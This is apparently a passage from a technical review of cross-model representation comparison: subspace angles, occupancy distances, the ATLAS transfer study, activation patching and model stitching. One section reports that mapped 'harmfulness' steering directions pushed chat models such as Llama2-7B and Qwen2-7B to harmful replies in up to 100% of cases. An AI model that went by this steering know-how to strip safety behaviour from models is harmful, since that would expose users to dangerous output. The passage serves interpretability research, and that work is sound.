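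Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, also built their baseline from the data. They compared 12-dimensional subspaces of monkeys' motor cortex activity during different wrist and hand movements, using 45 to 91 recorded units. For the baseline, they generated artificial activity that kept the real patterns over time and across movement targets but not the relations among neurons. The first three angles between the real subspaces averaged 8°, 11° and 15°. The baseline angles fell below about 31°, 39° and 45° less than 0.1% of the time, so the real subspaces were far more similar than expected by chance.

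Even an overlap far above chance may not be specific to the property under study. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same replies after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. For each of four topics, the four main directions of the difference formed a "persona" subspace. These subspaces overlapped at 0.513, which is 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces built in the same way for writing style overlapped at 0.801, which Nadaf attributes to style contrasts being much the same in every topic. The comparison with chance therefore could not show that persona was distinct from style. Nadaf showed this separately by finding that about 82% of the common persona subspace lay outside the common style subspace.

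### Where the points lie

Principal angles compare the directions of two subspaces, but not where the activations lie along those directions. Occupancy agreement measures this by comparing the distributions of activations within the subspace, usually with one of two distances.

The squared Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of n points, it is

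W² = min over π of (1/n) Σ_i ‖a_i − b_π(i)‖²,

where π ranges over all ways of pairing the points. The energy distance compares typical distances between the sets with typical distances within them:

E = 2·mean‖a − b‖ − mean‖a − a′‖ − mean‖b − b′‖.

Both are zero if the two sets are identical. For example, all the points in this table lie on the same line, so the principal angle is always 0°:

| First set | Second set | Squared Wasserstein | Energy |
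|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | −3, 3 | 4 | 2 |
| −1, 1 | 3, 5 | 16 | 6 |

The second row differs in spread and the third in position. A comparison of subspaces alone would treat all three rows as perfect matches.

### From Gemma to Phi

ATLAS, published by Seneque and colleagues in April 2026, uses both kinds of test. They started with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, and trained it further on a constitution, a written set of principles for its behaviour. To do this, they trained an adapter, a set of added weights that they could switch on and off. They compared the model's activations on the same tokens with and without the adapter, and looked for subspaces where the differences were concentrated. They call each of these local subspaces a chart, and a group of related charts a family.

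The main chart in the ATLAS study captured 310 of 320 reviewed Gemma outputs and all 84 outputs whose behavioural score had flipped. Since the chart captured almost every reviewed output, its capture of all 84 flipped outputs is weak evidence of a link to behaviour.

The ATLAS study then froze the family and looked for it in Phi-4 Mini, a Microsoft model with a residual stream of width 3,072. It did not train Phi and varied only the prompt, which contained either the constitution or a control text called null-random. The search covered six candidate sites: layers 23, 24 and 25, each during reasoning and during late reasoning. The study used 64 outputs set aside for this purpose to rank the sites, first by how closely they matched the Gemma family. It chose layer 24 during reasoning, froze that choice too, and moved on to a separate set of outputs.

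Subspace agreement requires a mean principal angle of at most 35° and no angle above 70°. Occupancy agreement requires a normalised squared Wasserstein distance of at most 0.55 and a normalised energy distance of at most 0.65. If both tests pass and behaviour fits, ATLAS calls the result exact identity. If subspace agreement and behaviour pass but occupancy fails, ATLAS calls it structural correspondence with redistribution, meaning that the same directions recur but the activations are distributed differently along them. The strongest claim, mediation, also requires interventions that change behaviour.

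The main evaluation compared 32 outputs under the constitution with 32 under the control text, on prompts that invited harmful or deceptive behaviour. Scores at the frozen site separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.984 (95% interval 0.952 to 1.000). The best of 21 controls, which included random directions and directions perpendicular to the chosen ones, reached 0.669. The result met the criterion for subspace agreement but not the one for occupancy agreement, so it counted as correspondence with redistribution.

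A second evaluation, on honesty and deception, used the same site and the same numbers of outputs. The AUC was 0.622, with an interval from 0.441 to 0.785 that includes chance, and it did not beat the strongest controls. Seneque and colleagues treat this result as weak supporting evidence.

The first result is impressive, but it rests on fewer than 64 independent observations. The confirmatory prompts came from 16 items, each written as an original, a paraphrase and a matched harmless or honest version. If the bootstrap resampled outputs one by one, its interval is too narrow. The two groups also had different prompts, but Phi often met the behavioural standard in both. In an audit of 48 outputs per condition, 43 met it under the constitution and 32 under the control text. The score separates the conditions almost perfectly, so it tracks something besides good and bad behaviour, quite possibly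 the text of the prompt.

The occupancy failure is less informative about the two models than it appears, because Seneque and colleagues' analysis of the failure compared the constitution outputs with the control outputs at the same site in Phi, not Gemma's activations with Phi's. During reasoning, the Wasserstein measure was 1.72 to 1.78 and the energy measure 1.43 to 1.46, far above both limits. But an AUC of 0.984 implies that the two groups' average scores are about three standard deviations apart. Groups that far apart should occupy different places, so this version of the occupancy test almost has to fail when the behavioural test succeeds. The measures can detect a close match, since two neighbouring layers had distances of only 0.02 and 0.01.

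### From Gemma to mice

Seneque and colleagues next applied the frozen family to recordings from mouse frontal cortex. The recordings came from *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* (Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues, 2022). The mice used their whiskers to feel where a pole stood, waited about a second, and then licked left or right for water. The experiment also tested how frontal cortex activity depended on inputs from other brain regions.

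The mean AUC across five held-out mice was 0.72, and the fold gap was positive in every mouse. Subspace agreement passed in all five folds, and occupancy agreement passed in four. Occupancy agreement failed in the fold where the scores separated the two conditions perfectly. We would expect this failure if the occupancy test also compared the conditions with each other. If it instead compared the held-out mouse with the training mice, the failure would mean that the mouse that contributed most to the average gap was also the least typical of the five.

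A match between these systems is hard to interpret. The mice were deciding where to lick, not following a constitution, and Seneque and colleagues claim only that a similar geometry recurs, explicitly not that the two systems represent the same things. Yet the mice scored higher than Phi on both average structural support (0.63 against 0.56) and occupancy. If these scores measured resemblance to Gemma in any ordinary sense, we would expect another language model to score higher than a mouse. The scores may not be comparable across such different data, but in that case we can't use them to judge how strong either match is.

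"Redistribution" also has a broader meaning in the mouse results. Of the three versions of the family, reasoning had the largest gap and late reasoning had the best structural fit. But when the researchers searched the mouse data without reference to Gemma, the answer version ranked first in all 15 training folds. Seneque and colleagues interpret the differences as one family whose members play different roles in different systems. That may be right, but the hypothesis is difficult to refute when all three versions can count as the same family.

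### How discriminating is subspace agreement?

The most useful check in ATLAS is a multiple-choice task where the main claim did not hold. Seneque and colleagues compared 256 outputs under the constitution with 256 under the control text.

| Test | AUC | Subspace agreement | Occupancy agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, main evaluation | 0.984 | Pass | Fail |
| Mice, five folds | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
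| Multiple choice, reasoning site | 0.434 | Pass | Fail |
| Multiple choice, answer site | 0.452 | Pass | Fail |
| Multiple choice, high-confidence subset | 0.53 | Fail | Fail |

At both main sites, subspace agreement passed even though the scores' AUC was below chance. With this many outputs, an AUC of 0.434 would be more than two standard errors below chance if the outputs were independent, so noise is not an obvious explanation. Subspace agreement failed only on a subset of confident answers, where the AUC was slightly above chance. The test can therefore fail, but its results did not track behaviour in this task.

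Another multiple-choice analysis supports the same conclusion. The researchers checked whether each of 384 outputs fell within the region defined by the Gemma family. Under the constitution, 110 of 192 did, and under the control text none did. Of the 274 rejections, 268 were for being too far from the centre of the region and six were for too large an angle. An output may have failed on both counts, but the averages also show that the two conditions differed much more in position than in direction. The average normalised distance was 7.10 for the control outputs and 3.48 for the constitution outputs, while the average normalised angles were 2.25 and 2.04.

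Seneque and colleagues reasonably conclude from the multiple-choice results that a positive claim needs behaviour, controls and structure to agree, not just a nearby signal. Their main Phi result meets that standard. But if subspaces also pass the agreement test when behaviour changes in the wrong direction, passing adds little to the behavioural evidence. To tell how much it adds, we would need to know how often unrelated subspaces pass the same test, including subspaces built in the same way for an unrelated property, like Nadaf's style control.

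### What 35° and 70° allow

The limits are the same round numbers for every dataset, whereas Gallego and colleagues computed a separate limit for each angle from artificial data. A fixed limit can be too strict or too loose. In Nadaf's model, the typical angle was about 45° between persona subspaces and 25° between style subspaces. A limit of 35° would accept the style match but reject the persona match, even though the persona match is 657 times the chance level.

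The limits also allow partial matches. For example, two six-dimensional subspaces could share three directions exactly and differ by 70° in the other three. Their mean angle would be 35° and their maximum 70°, so they would barely pass.

A pass is stronger evidence in a higher-dimensional space. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) gives a formula for the distribution of the largest angle between random subspaces. For six-dimensional subspaces, the probability that this angle is below 70° is effectively zero in a 3,072-dimensional space and about 2% in a 12-dimensional space. The probability would be higher if real activity favoured certain directions or if several candidates were tried.

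Gemma and Phi have different widths, and the neurons in one mouse have no counterparts in another. Yang and colleagues recorded only 23 to 43 neurons at a time. Any angle between these systems must therefore be measured in a space the researchers constructed, and neither Phi's width nor the number of neurons gives the chance level. If that space has only a dozen dimensions, agreement in five folds is much less surprising than it would be in Phi's full residual stream, especially if the folds share training data.

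### Choosing a site by its structure

ATLAS distinguishes discovery from structural validation. Discovery is the search for the site most useful for separating or changing behaviour, while structural validation is the search for the site most similar to the original family. The two can give different results. In Phi, discovery led to a broader reasoning site with an AUC of 0.778, and in the mice each way of ranking put a different version of the family first.

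The distinction is useful because a convenient place to intervene need not correspond to anything in the source model. It also led Seneque and colleagues to report the late-reasoning version, which had an AUC of 0.72 in the mouse data, instead of the reasoning version, which had the highest AUC at 0.82. That makes it less likely that they simply looked for the best behavioural score.

The five passes out of five are partly a result of the selection, because the researchers chose the version that best met the structural criteria. In Phi, the AUC is more independent of that selection, because they chose the site using separate outputs and gave priority to structural fit.

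The order of the runs on Phi weakens that independence somewhat. An earlier run, which relied partly on automatic labels, chose a different site among the six and scored the same confirmatory outputs. The corrected run chose its site using only the discovery outputs, but by then the researchers were already familiar with the confirmatory outputs. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation came after some exposure to Phi's behaviour.

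The labels are another weak point. A single reviewer judged all the confirmatory outputs and could see both the condition each came from and its automatic rating. The reviewer changed 41 labels in the main evaluation and 32 in the second, and Seneque and colleagues report that the headline separation depends heavily on this review. Many corrections were probably justified, because the automatic rules were based mainly on how an answer began. The reviewer also could not see the continuous scores used to rank the sites. Still, a reviewer who knows the condition may resolve doubtful cases in its favour, and a second reviewer who did not know it could have measured how much this mattered.

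### Interventions that changed little

If the subspace contributes to behaviour, changing activations within it should change what the model does. In Gemma, inserting activations at the main chart lowered the behavioural score by 0.057. Inserting them in the perpendicular directions lowered it by the same amount, and inserting them in random directions had no effect. In Phi, the closest comparable intervention improved six outputs, worsened seven and left eleven unchanged.

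These tests were small and could have missed a modest effect, but they provide no evidence that either model uses the subspace to produce the behaviour. The Gemma result is more troubling because the family came from that model. Similarly, changing Phi's prompt altered the internal classification of about 30% of outputs but the final behavioural score of only 3% to 6%.

Seneque and colleagues accept most of these limits. They rule out exact identity and mediation, and say the result does not provide a ready-to-use monitor. They also fixed the family, the six candidate sites and the criteria for success in the mice before the corresponding tests, and reported the multiple-choice failure in detail. Fixing these choices in advance protects the main Phi result against an unlimited search for a good score, but it doesn't make a permissive structural test stricter. The evidence for a transferable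 behavioural signal in Phi is therefore considerably better than the evidence for shared geometry.

### The same subspace with different numbers

Even if two systems' subspaces agreed beyond doubt, that wouldn't mean the systems represent the same things in the same places. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) show this in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, using a setting where they knew the correct correspondence.

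ATLAS trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 113, so the count returns to 0 after 112. Each model learned the task in two "languages" that shared no tokens but passed through the same layers. For each language, the study averaged the activations for each answer and found the eight main directions along which these 113 averages varied.

| Comparison, average over 20 models | Result | Baseline |
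|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two languages' subspaces | 0.944 | 0.211 for random subspaces |
| Cosine between the same number in both languages | 0.015 | about 0 |
| Reading one language's answer with the other's output tokens | 1.1% correct | 0.9% by guessing |

(The overlap here is the mean cosine, not the mean squared cosine. That is why the random baseline is 0.211, although k/d is 8/128, or 0.06. On the squared measure, the languages' overlap would still be at least 0.89.)

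The shared subspace also mattered for the task. Removing one language's subspace from the activations lowered accuracy in the other language by 99 percentage points, while removing a subspace taken from a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points. So accuracy in both languages depended on nearly the same directions, but a number's position in one language gave almost no information about its position in the other.

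Addition alone can't settle which number is which. If every number in one language is doubled, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. More generally, one can replace each input x by mx + c and each answer y by my + 2c, because

(ma + c) + (mb + c) = m(a + b) + 2c.

Since m can take 112 values and c can take 113, there are 12,656 consistent ways to relabel the numbers, and no training example distinguishes the intended one from the rest.

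Other tasks remove some of this freedom. Subtraction distinguishes zero from the other numbers, since a − a = 0 for every number a. In models trained on subtraction alone, the cosine between the two models' vectors for zero rose to 0.907, while the other numbers stayed unaligned. Taking the larger of two numbers reveals their order, and combining this task with addition leaves only one possible labelling. The average cosine then rose from 0.015 to 0.843.

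The subspace overlap was 0.924 in the models trained on both tasks, slightly lower than the 0.944 in those trained on addition alone. Overlap therefore could not be used to tell whether the numbers matched, but classifier transfer could. Riemenschneider and Frank froze the models, trained a classifier in one language to recognise sums equal to 1, and tested it in the other. The classifier was right 50% of the time in the models trained on addition alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time in those trained on both tasks.

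Subspace overlap doesn't depend on how inputs are paired, so shuffling the 113 numbers in one language would leave the directions of variation unchanged and the overlap at 0.944. Shuffling therefore can't provide a baseline here, as it does for bridges and distance comparisons.

Comparing occupancy also fails to check whether each input is in the same place in both systems. Suppose both systems space 113 numbers evenly around the same circle, but the second has every number one place further along. The subspaces and the sets of points are identical, so all principal angles and both distribution distances are zero, even though no number is in the same place. Two systems could therefore pass both of the structural tests in ATLAS despite this difference. Only a comparison of matched inputs, or a behavioural test that depends on them, would reveal it.

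Riemenschneider and Frank studied tiny single-layer models in which both languages shared one residual stream. Separately trained models had an overlap of only 0.216, about the chance level, so comparing them requires a map first. Fitting that map on matched inputs and testing it on held-out ones provides information that the subspaces alone don't, about how the two models correspond. If the map aligns only the main directions or the overall distributions, the correspondence remains ambiguous.

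## Whether the target model can use the mapped activations

A map fitted on matched inputs links each source activation to a target activation. To test whether the target model can compute with a mapped activation, researchers insert it into the model while it is running and measure the change in the model's output. This test is needed because a good fit doesn't show that the target can use the result.

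Running the target model on the mapped activations tests more than how well the map predicts them. In an earlier example, a map with an R² of 0.99 predicted the target's first unit perfectly but always gave 0 for the second. Suppose the target's next layer uses only the sign of the second unit. If a researcher replaces the target's activations with the mapped ones, the second unit is 0 for every input, so that layer's output never changes. The error barely lowers R² because R² weights directions by their variance rather than by their effect on the output, which the intervention measures.

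### Three interventions and their controls

Let s be the source's activation, h the target's activation at the chosen layer, and f the map. Replacing a state means setting h to f(s). Adding a direction means setting h to h + αvW, where v is a direction found in the source, W is a linear map and α is the strength. The third intervention, model stitching, maps the source's activations at every position and reads them out through the target's later layers. In its shortest form, the only part of the target it uses is the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each token.

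These interventions differ in how much the map must get right. Addition keeps the target's own state, so the map only has to get one direction roughly right. When the state is replaced, the map must supply everything the later layers need at that position. Stitching requires this at every position.

| Intervention | Check that it can work | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a state | The target's own state, reinserted or taken from the other input | Random vector of equal norm; mapped state from the wrong input |
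| Adding a direction | The target's own direction for the same property | Random direction of equal norm; mapped direction for another property |
| Reading out through later layers | The target's later layers run on its own states | Source with random weights; mapped states from the wrong inputs |

Reinserting the target's own state for the same input tests the code, since the output should not change. Inserting a random vector with the same norm (length) as the mapped state shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Inserting a mapped state from the wrong input shows whether the effect depends on the state's specific content or only on the general character of mapped states. For stitching, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using a randomly initialised source network to measure how much the stitch itself has learned.

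### A close fit that broke the target

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M's activations at layer 8 to Pythia-410M's at layer 16. Both layers are about two thirds of the way through their models, and the researchers chose them before the final run. The models share a tokenizer, so every position in a prompt has an exact counterpart. On activations scaled to length one, the map's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's activations and explained 88% of their variance.

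They then gave both models 396 questions that needed several steps of reasoning about a text. An answer counted as right if it contained the correct word or phrase.

| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No injection | 8.8% |
| Target's own state reinserted | 8.8% |
| Source writes text for the target to read | 8.3% |
| Mapped state added at a scale of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| Partial replacement, blending weight 0.3 | 4.9% |
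| Full replacement | 0.3% |
| Full replacement, rescaled to the target's norm | 0.8% |
| Mapped state from the wrong input | 0.5% |
| Random vector of equal norm | 0.0% |
| All zeros | 0.3% |

Replacing the target's own states with mapped ones was about as harmful as inserting zeros. This was partly a problem of scale, since the mapped states had an average length of 0.85 and the target's own states 68.7. But rescaling them raised the score only to 0.8%, or three questions out of 396. Mapped states from the right and wrong inputs did about equally badly, so there is no sign that information about the particular question reached the target.

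A cosine of 0.97 corresponds to an angle of about 13°, so even after rescaling, the typical error is about 23% of the state's length, which is larger than the cosine might suggest. A useful further control would have been to add a random error of that size to the target's own state, to test whether the map's errors were unusually harmful or whether any error that large would disrupt the target.

Addition made no clear difference. The gain over no injection was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −0.4 to 1.3. However, the intervention was very small, because a scale of 0.01 makes the added vector at most about 1% as long as the state it is added to.

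The low baseline also limits what the test could show. Without injection, the target got only 35 questions right, and some of those may have been accidental matches. When Zhang and Xin audited 65 outputs that a looser matching rule had counted as right, only five properly answered the question, all from the condition where the source wrote text. In 29 others, the correct phrase appeared but not as the answer. The fall to 0.3% may therefore mainly show that the target stopped writing coherently about the text, not that it lost an ability to reason.

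A better map couldn't have improved the answers much either, because the researchers fitted the map to predict the target's own activations, so a perfect one would have reproduced the baseline of 8.8%. Text from the source also didn't help, which suggests that the smaller model had little to contribute. The experiment is good evidence that a close fit can produce unusable states, but weak evidence about whether models could communicate through activations on a task where one of them knows more.

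### Adding a mapped direction

Steering directions have transferred much better. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used maps fitted by least squares to move directions for eleven concepts between chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. This table gives the share of harmful replies after they added a direction for harmfulness. Where there are two figures, each is for a different source model.

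| Target | No direction | Target's own direction | Map fitted on harmfulness texts | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0% | 96% | 96%, 96% | 94%, 36% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 88% | 90%, 88% | 42%, 32% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 4% | 100% | 96%, 98% | 38%, 64% |

With maps fitted on the concept's own texts, the mapped directions worked as well as the target's own. But this may be largely a matter of algebra. For seven of the eleven concepts, the direction is the average difference between the activations for positive and negative examples. If the map W reproduces the target's activations on those same examples exactly, then

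mean(s⁺ − s⁻)W = mean(s⁺W − s⁻W) = mean(h⁺ − h⁻),

which is the target's own direction. As explained earlier, an unpenalised map fitted on few enough examples can do that even between unrelated models. For these seven concepts, the mapped directions gave probabilities within about two percentage points of those from the target's own directions, as this explanation would predict. (The direction for harmfulness is a principal component of the differences, so the argument holds only approximately there.)

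The last column is therefore the better test. Across the six pairs of models, an average of 51% of replies were harmful, compared with 94% when the map was fitted on harmfulness texts. That is still a large effect, and the algebra can't explain it. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* found a similar drop for refusal when the fitting data included no prompts from the task.

As controls, Huang and colleagues added the source model's concept directions to the target model either unmapped or mapped with a random matrix. On questions with two possible answers, both controls moved the target's probabilities towards 50%, which was often the opposite of the change the concept should produce. A random matrix changes a vector's length as well as its direction, so the random-map test is not the equal-norm control. The added vectors may simply have disrupted the model.

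A steering direction can also have a stronger effect in the target model than in its source model. Qwen2-0.5B gave harmful replies at most 54% of the time when steered with its own harmfulness direction. With the same direction mapped to it, Qwen2-7B gave them 86% or 88% of the time (the paper gives both figures). The larger model could already write such replies, and the direction only had to trigger them.

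Kim and Han used anchor coordinates instead of fitting a map. They averaged a behaviour's direction over several source models in these coordinates, then converted it into a direction for a new model by weighting the new model's activations for the 300 anchor prompts. This required no examples of the behaviour from the new model. Adding the direction raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points on prompts from benchmarks not used to find it. Typical effects across the range of steering strengths were smaller. But the method used no regression that could have learned the translation from examples of refusal, so the result is more informative than a larger effect from a map fitted on those examples.

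### Replacing the state of a single word

Replacement has also worked in a more limited form. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used small models that had each learned only one language. They used sentences and their translations to fit a rotation at every layer between an English model and another model. They then gave the English model a prompt about one country's capital and the other model a prompt about a different country's. From a chosen layer up to the last, they replaced the other model's state at the country's name with the rotated English state.

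An intervention counted as a success if it raised the log-probability of the English prompt's answer. For example, if the English prompt was about Spain and the German one about France, the probability of Madrid had to rise.

| Inserted state | Success across five target languages |
|---|---|
| The target's own state for the other country | 76% to 98% |
| Rotated English state | 66% to 85% |
| Random vector with the English activations' mean and covariance | about 50% |
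| English state without rotation | below 50% |

For German, the rotated state succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 98% for the German model's own state. Measured from the 50% level, the rotated state achieved 73% of the own state's effect. Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotation on averages over whole sentences, but this test applied it to a new task and at a single word. With no refitting and a fixed starting layer, the rotation also beat the random control on six other kinds of fact, though the intervals overlapped for three of the seven kinds.

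The measure is lenient because Madrid's probability can rise while Paris remains the most likely answer, so a success rate of 85% doesn't mean that 85% of the answers changed. For the main comparison, the researchers chose the starting layer separately for each language, partly by how well the rotation worked there. Each language has 870 pairs of prompts, which is the number of ordered pairs that 30 countries would give, so they aren't 870 independent tests.

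A rotated state from a third country would have been a better control than the random vector. Substituting any plausible country for France might make Paris less likely and other capitals more likely. If a rotated state for Japan raised Madrid's probability as often as the one for Spain did, the rotation would convey little more than "some other country".

*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that in the same family of models, inserting activations without any learned map moved the target's predictions towards the source's meaning, most strongly in early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with the later study, where the unrotated state did worse than a random vector. Zhou and colleagues also found that raw final-layer activations matched the right translation only 0.2% of the time, compared with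 88.7% after a rotation. Their result is expected if separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so for now the case for patching without a map is weak.

### Speaking through another model's output head

*Ventriloquist LLMs* uses only the target's output head to read the mapped activations. At every step, the source processes the text so far, a linear map converts its last activation, and the target's frozen output head chooses the next token. The paper tests this on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, where guessing would score about 25%.

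| Source | Output head | Source alone | Head's own model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |
| Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemma3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 70 | 21 |

The combined score follows the source model's score because the source computes the answer and the target's output head only converts it into a token. Qwen still scores 68 through the output head of a model that itself scores 22, and the mapped score did not exceed the source's own in any of the ten combinations.

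Generating open-ended text is harder, because errors can build up over many tokens. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the better combinations 3.0 on average and the worse ones 1.1, compared with 4.5 for good unmodified models. Among 23 pairs of larger models, text quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text in the same way. The pairs aren't independent, because they share models, but the correlation makes sense if the map mainly translates between vocabularies.

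The same paper found that maps between layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth gave 0% accuracy. However, the test sent the mapped states straight to the output head, skipping the target's remaining layers. A model's own middle-layer states might also fail this test, because its later layers have not yet prepared them for output. The result therefore doesn't rule out a correspondence between the two models' middle layers. Testing whether the target can use a mapped middle state requires running its remaining layers on that state.

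### Bridges trained to be useful

All these maps aim to reproduce the target's activations or were fitted without regard to the target's performance. A map can instead be trained on whether the target gets the right answer. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a large Qwen model as the source and a small one as the target. At each layer, a linear map transforms the source's activations and adds the result to the target's state at every prompt token except the last. The maps start at zero, so the target's behaviour is unchanged at first, and both models stay frozen.

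The gains were large, but a trainable bridge can improve the target without conveying anything useful from the source. If the source's signal were the same for every question, the bridge would add a learned constant, which can be enough to adapt a model to a task. Shen and colleagues therefore compared the bridge with four controls: a signal that doesn't depend on the question, the source's activations for an unrelated question, a bridge from the target to itself, and direct training of the target.

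| Task | Gain over the target alone | Margin over the best control |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-C science questions, answer only | +21.3 | +14.5 |
| MMLU-Redux, answer only | +28.9 | +21.4 |
| Chemistry, answer only | +39.5 | −1.0 |
| Chemistry, with written reasoning | +27.9 | +3.3 |
| GSM8K mathematics, with written reasoning | +8.5 | +0.2 |
| MATH500 mathematics, with written reasoning | +4.8 | −4.1 |

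(All figures are percentage points. The researchers trained the bridges for the first three rows on labelled answers and those for the last three by reinforcement learning.)

The target seems to gain information from the source on the first two tasks. On the answer-only chemistry questions, the bridge has the largest gain in the table, but a control does slightly better. A negative margin doesn't prove that the source contributed nothing, because the bridge and the directly trained target could reach similar accuracy in different ways. The control with an unrelated question tests more directly whether the bridge depends on the source's content.

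### What may separate success from failure

One likely factor is how much the mapped activations have to do. A steering direction is a single vector added to the target's own state, which still supplies the details of the prompt. Zhang and Xin replaced the state at every position in the prompt, while Zhou and colleagues replaced it at only one word and counted any increase in the log-probability of the correct output as a success. By that lenient measure, some of Zhang and Xin's replacements might also have counted as successes. Nobody knows whether the rotated English states would have supported a chain of reasoning.

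Depth probably matters too, but these studies don't isolate its effect. Near the output, a linear map can work just because the two models make similar predictions. In the middle, an error can still grow through the target's many remaining layers. But those layers might also correct small errors, and the successful patches between languages started in the first eight of twelve layers.

How a map is trained may matter more than its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that a general linear map predicted the target's activations better than a rotation did, with a mean squared error of 0.44 against 0.69, but the rotation was better at matching translations and transferring facts. They suggest this is because a rotation preserves angles, while the linear map stretches some directions to reduce the total error. That explanation is plausible, but the rotation may also have done better because it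 has less freedom to overfit.

Training for use should help most when a small error in the activations has a large effect on the output, and Zhang and Xin recommend it for that reason. But it makes success harder to interpret, because the training rewards anything that improves the answer, even if it has little to do with the correspondence between the models.

### Does the map find the translation or supply it?

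A trained map can make stitching succeed even when the target model has not learned the task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one image network to recognise background colours and another to recognise handwritten digits. They joined the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers and trained the map between them on pictures that contained only colour. The stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, although the digit network had learned nothing about colour.

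The clustered random vectors mentioned earlier gave a similar result. When the researchers fed them into the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it sorted them with 97% to 100% accuracy. (Stitching into the two earliest positions failed, with accuracy below 5%.)

In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a network to itself and trained the map to make every digit come out as the next one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers. If the classes are well separated, a linear map can learn any of the 3,628,800 ways to match ten classes to ten outputs. Success therefore can't show that the source's "7" already corresponded to the target's "7", because the training labels supplied that correspondence.

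In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched late layers of one image network into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. That would be strange if the map reproduced the activations those earlier layers normally receive, so they proposed that it finds different activations that happen to give similar results.

Fitting the map to the target's actual activations, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends, removes much of this freedom. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, object that it can also be too strict, since it penalises errors in directions that the later layers ignore. They propose testing whether the networks disregard the same things:

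1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the source's early layers represent it almost exactly like the original.
2. Train the stitch on these artificial images, using the target's own responses to them as a guide.
3. Test the stitch on real images.

If the source uses only colour, an artificial image may have the right colour but no recognisable digit. A target that relies on shape will respond differently to this image than to the original image, and the stitch will learn the wrong correspondence. With this method, networks that used different cues no longer looked misleadingly alike. Such inputs would be harder to construct for language models, which take discrete tokens.

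There is still a good argument that some successful interventions reveal structure the models already shared. The target's later layers are frozen, and a map fitted on one set of inputs can't learn a separate translation for each new case. If the map also transfers directions for concepts it wasn't fitted on, or facts outside its task, the models must agree on more than the examples used for fitting. The argument is stronger when the map is a rotation, because a rotation can't change distances to suit the task. It is also stronger for Kim and Han's method, which learns only the source models' behavioural direction.

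Separately trained models need a map between their coordinates even if their structure is identical. The strength of a successful transfer as evidence of shared structure depends on how much else the map could have learned from its training data. There is less opportunity for such learning when a rotation trained on translated sentences transfers facts than when a stitch trained on ten class labels only has to reproduce those ten.

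Even when the target can use the mapped activations, the agreement may be limited to the information that the intervention moved. If a patch at a country's name succeeds, the target's later layers can use the inserted state to recall a capital, but the two models may still recall capitals in different ways. Success in one direction also doesn't show that the source could use the target's states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* calls two representations functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions, and only for the task in question.
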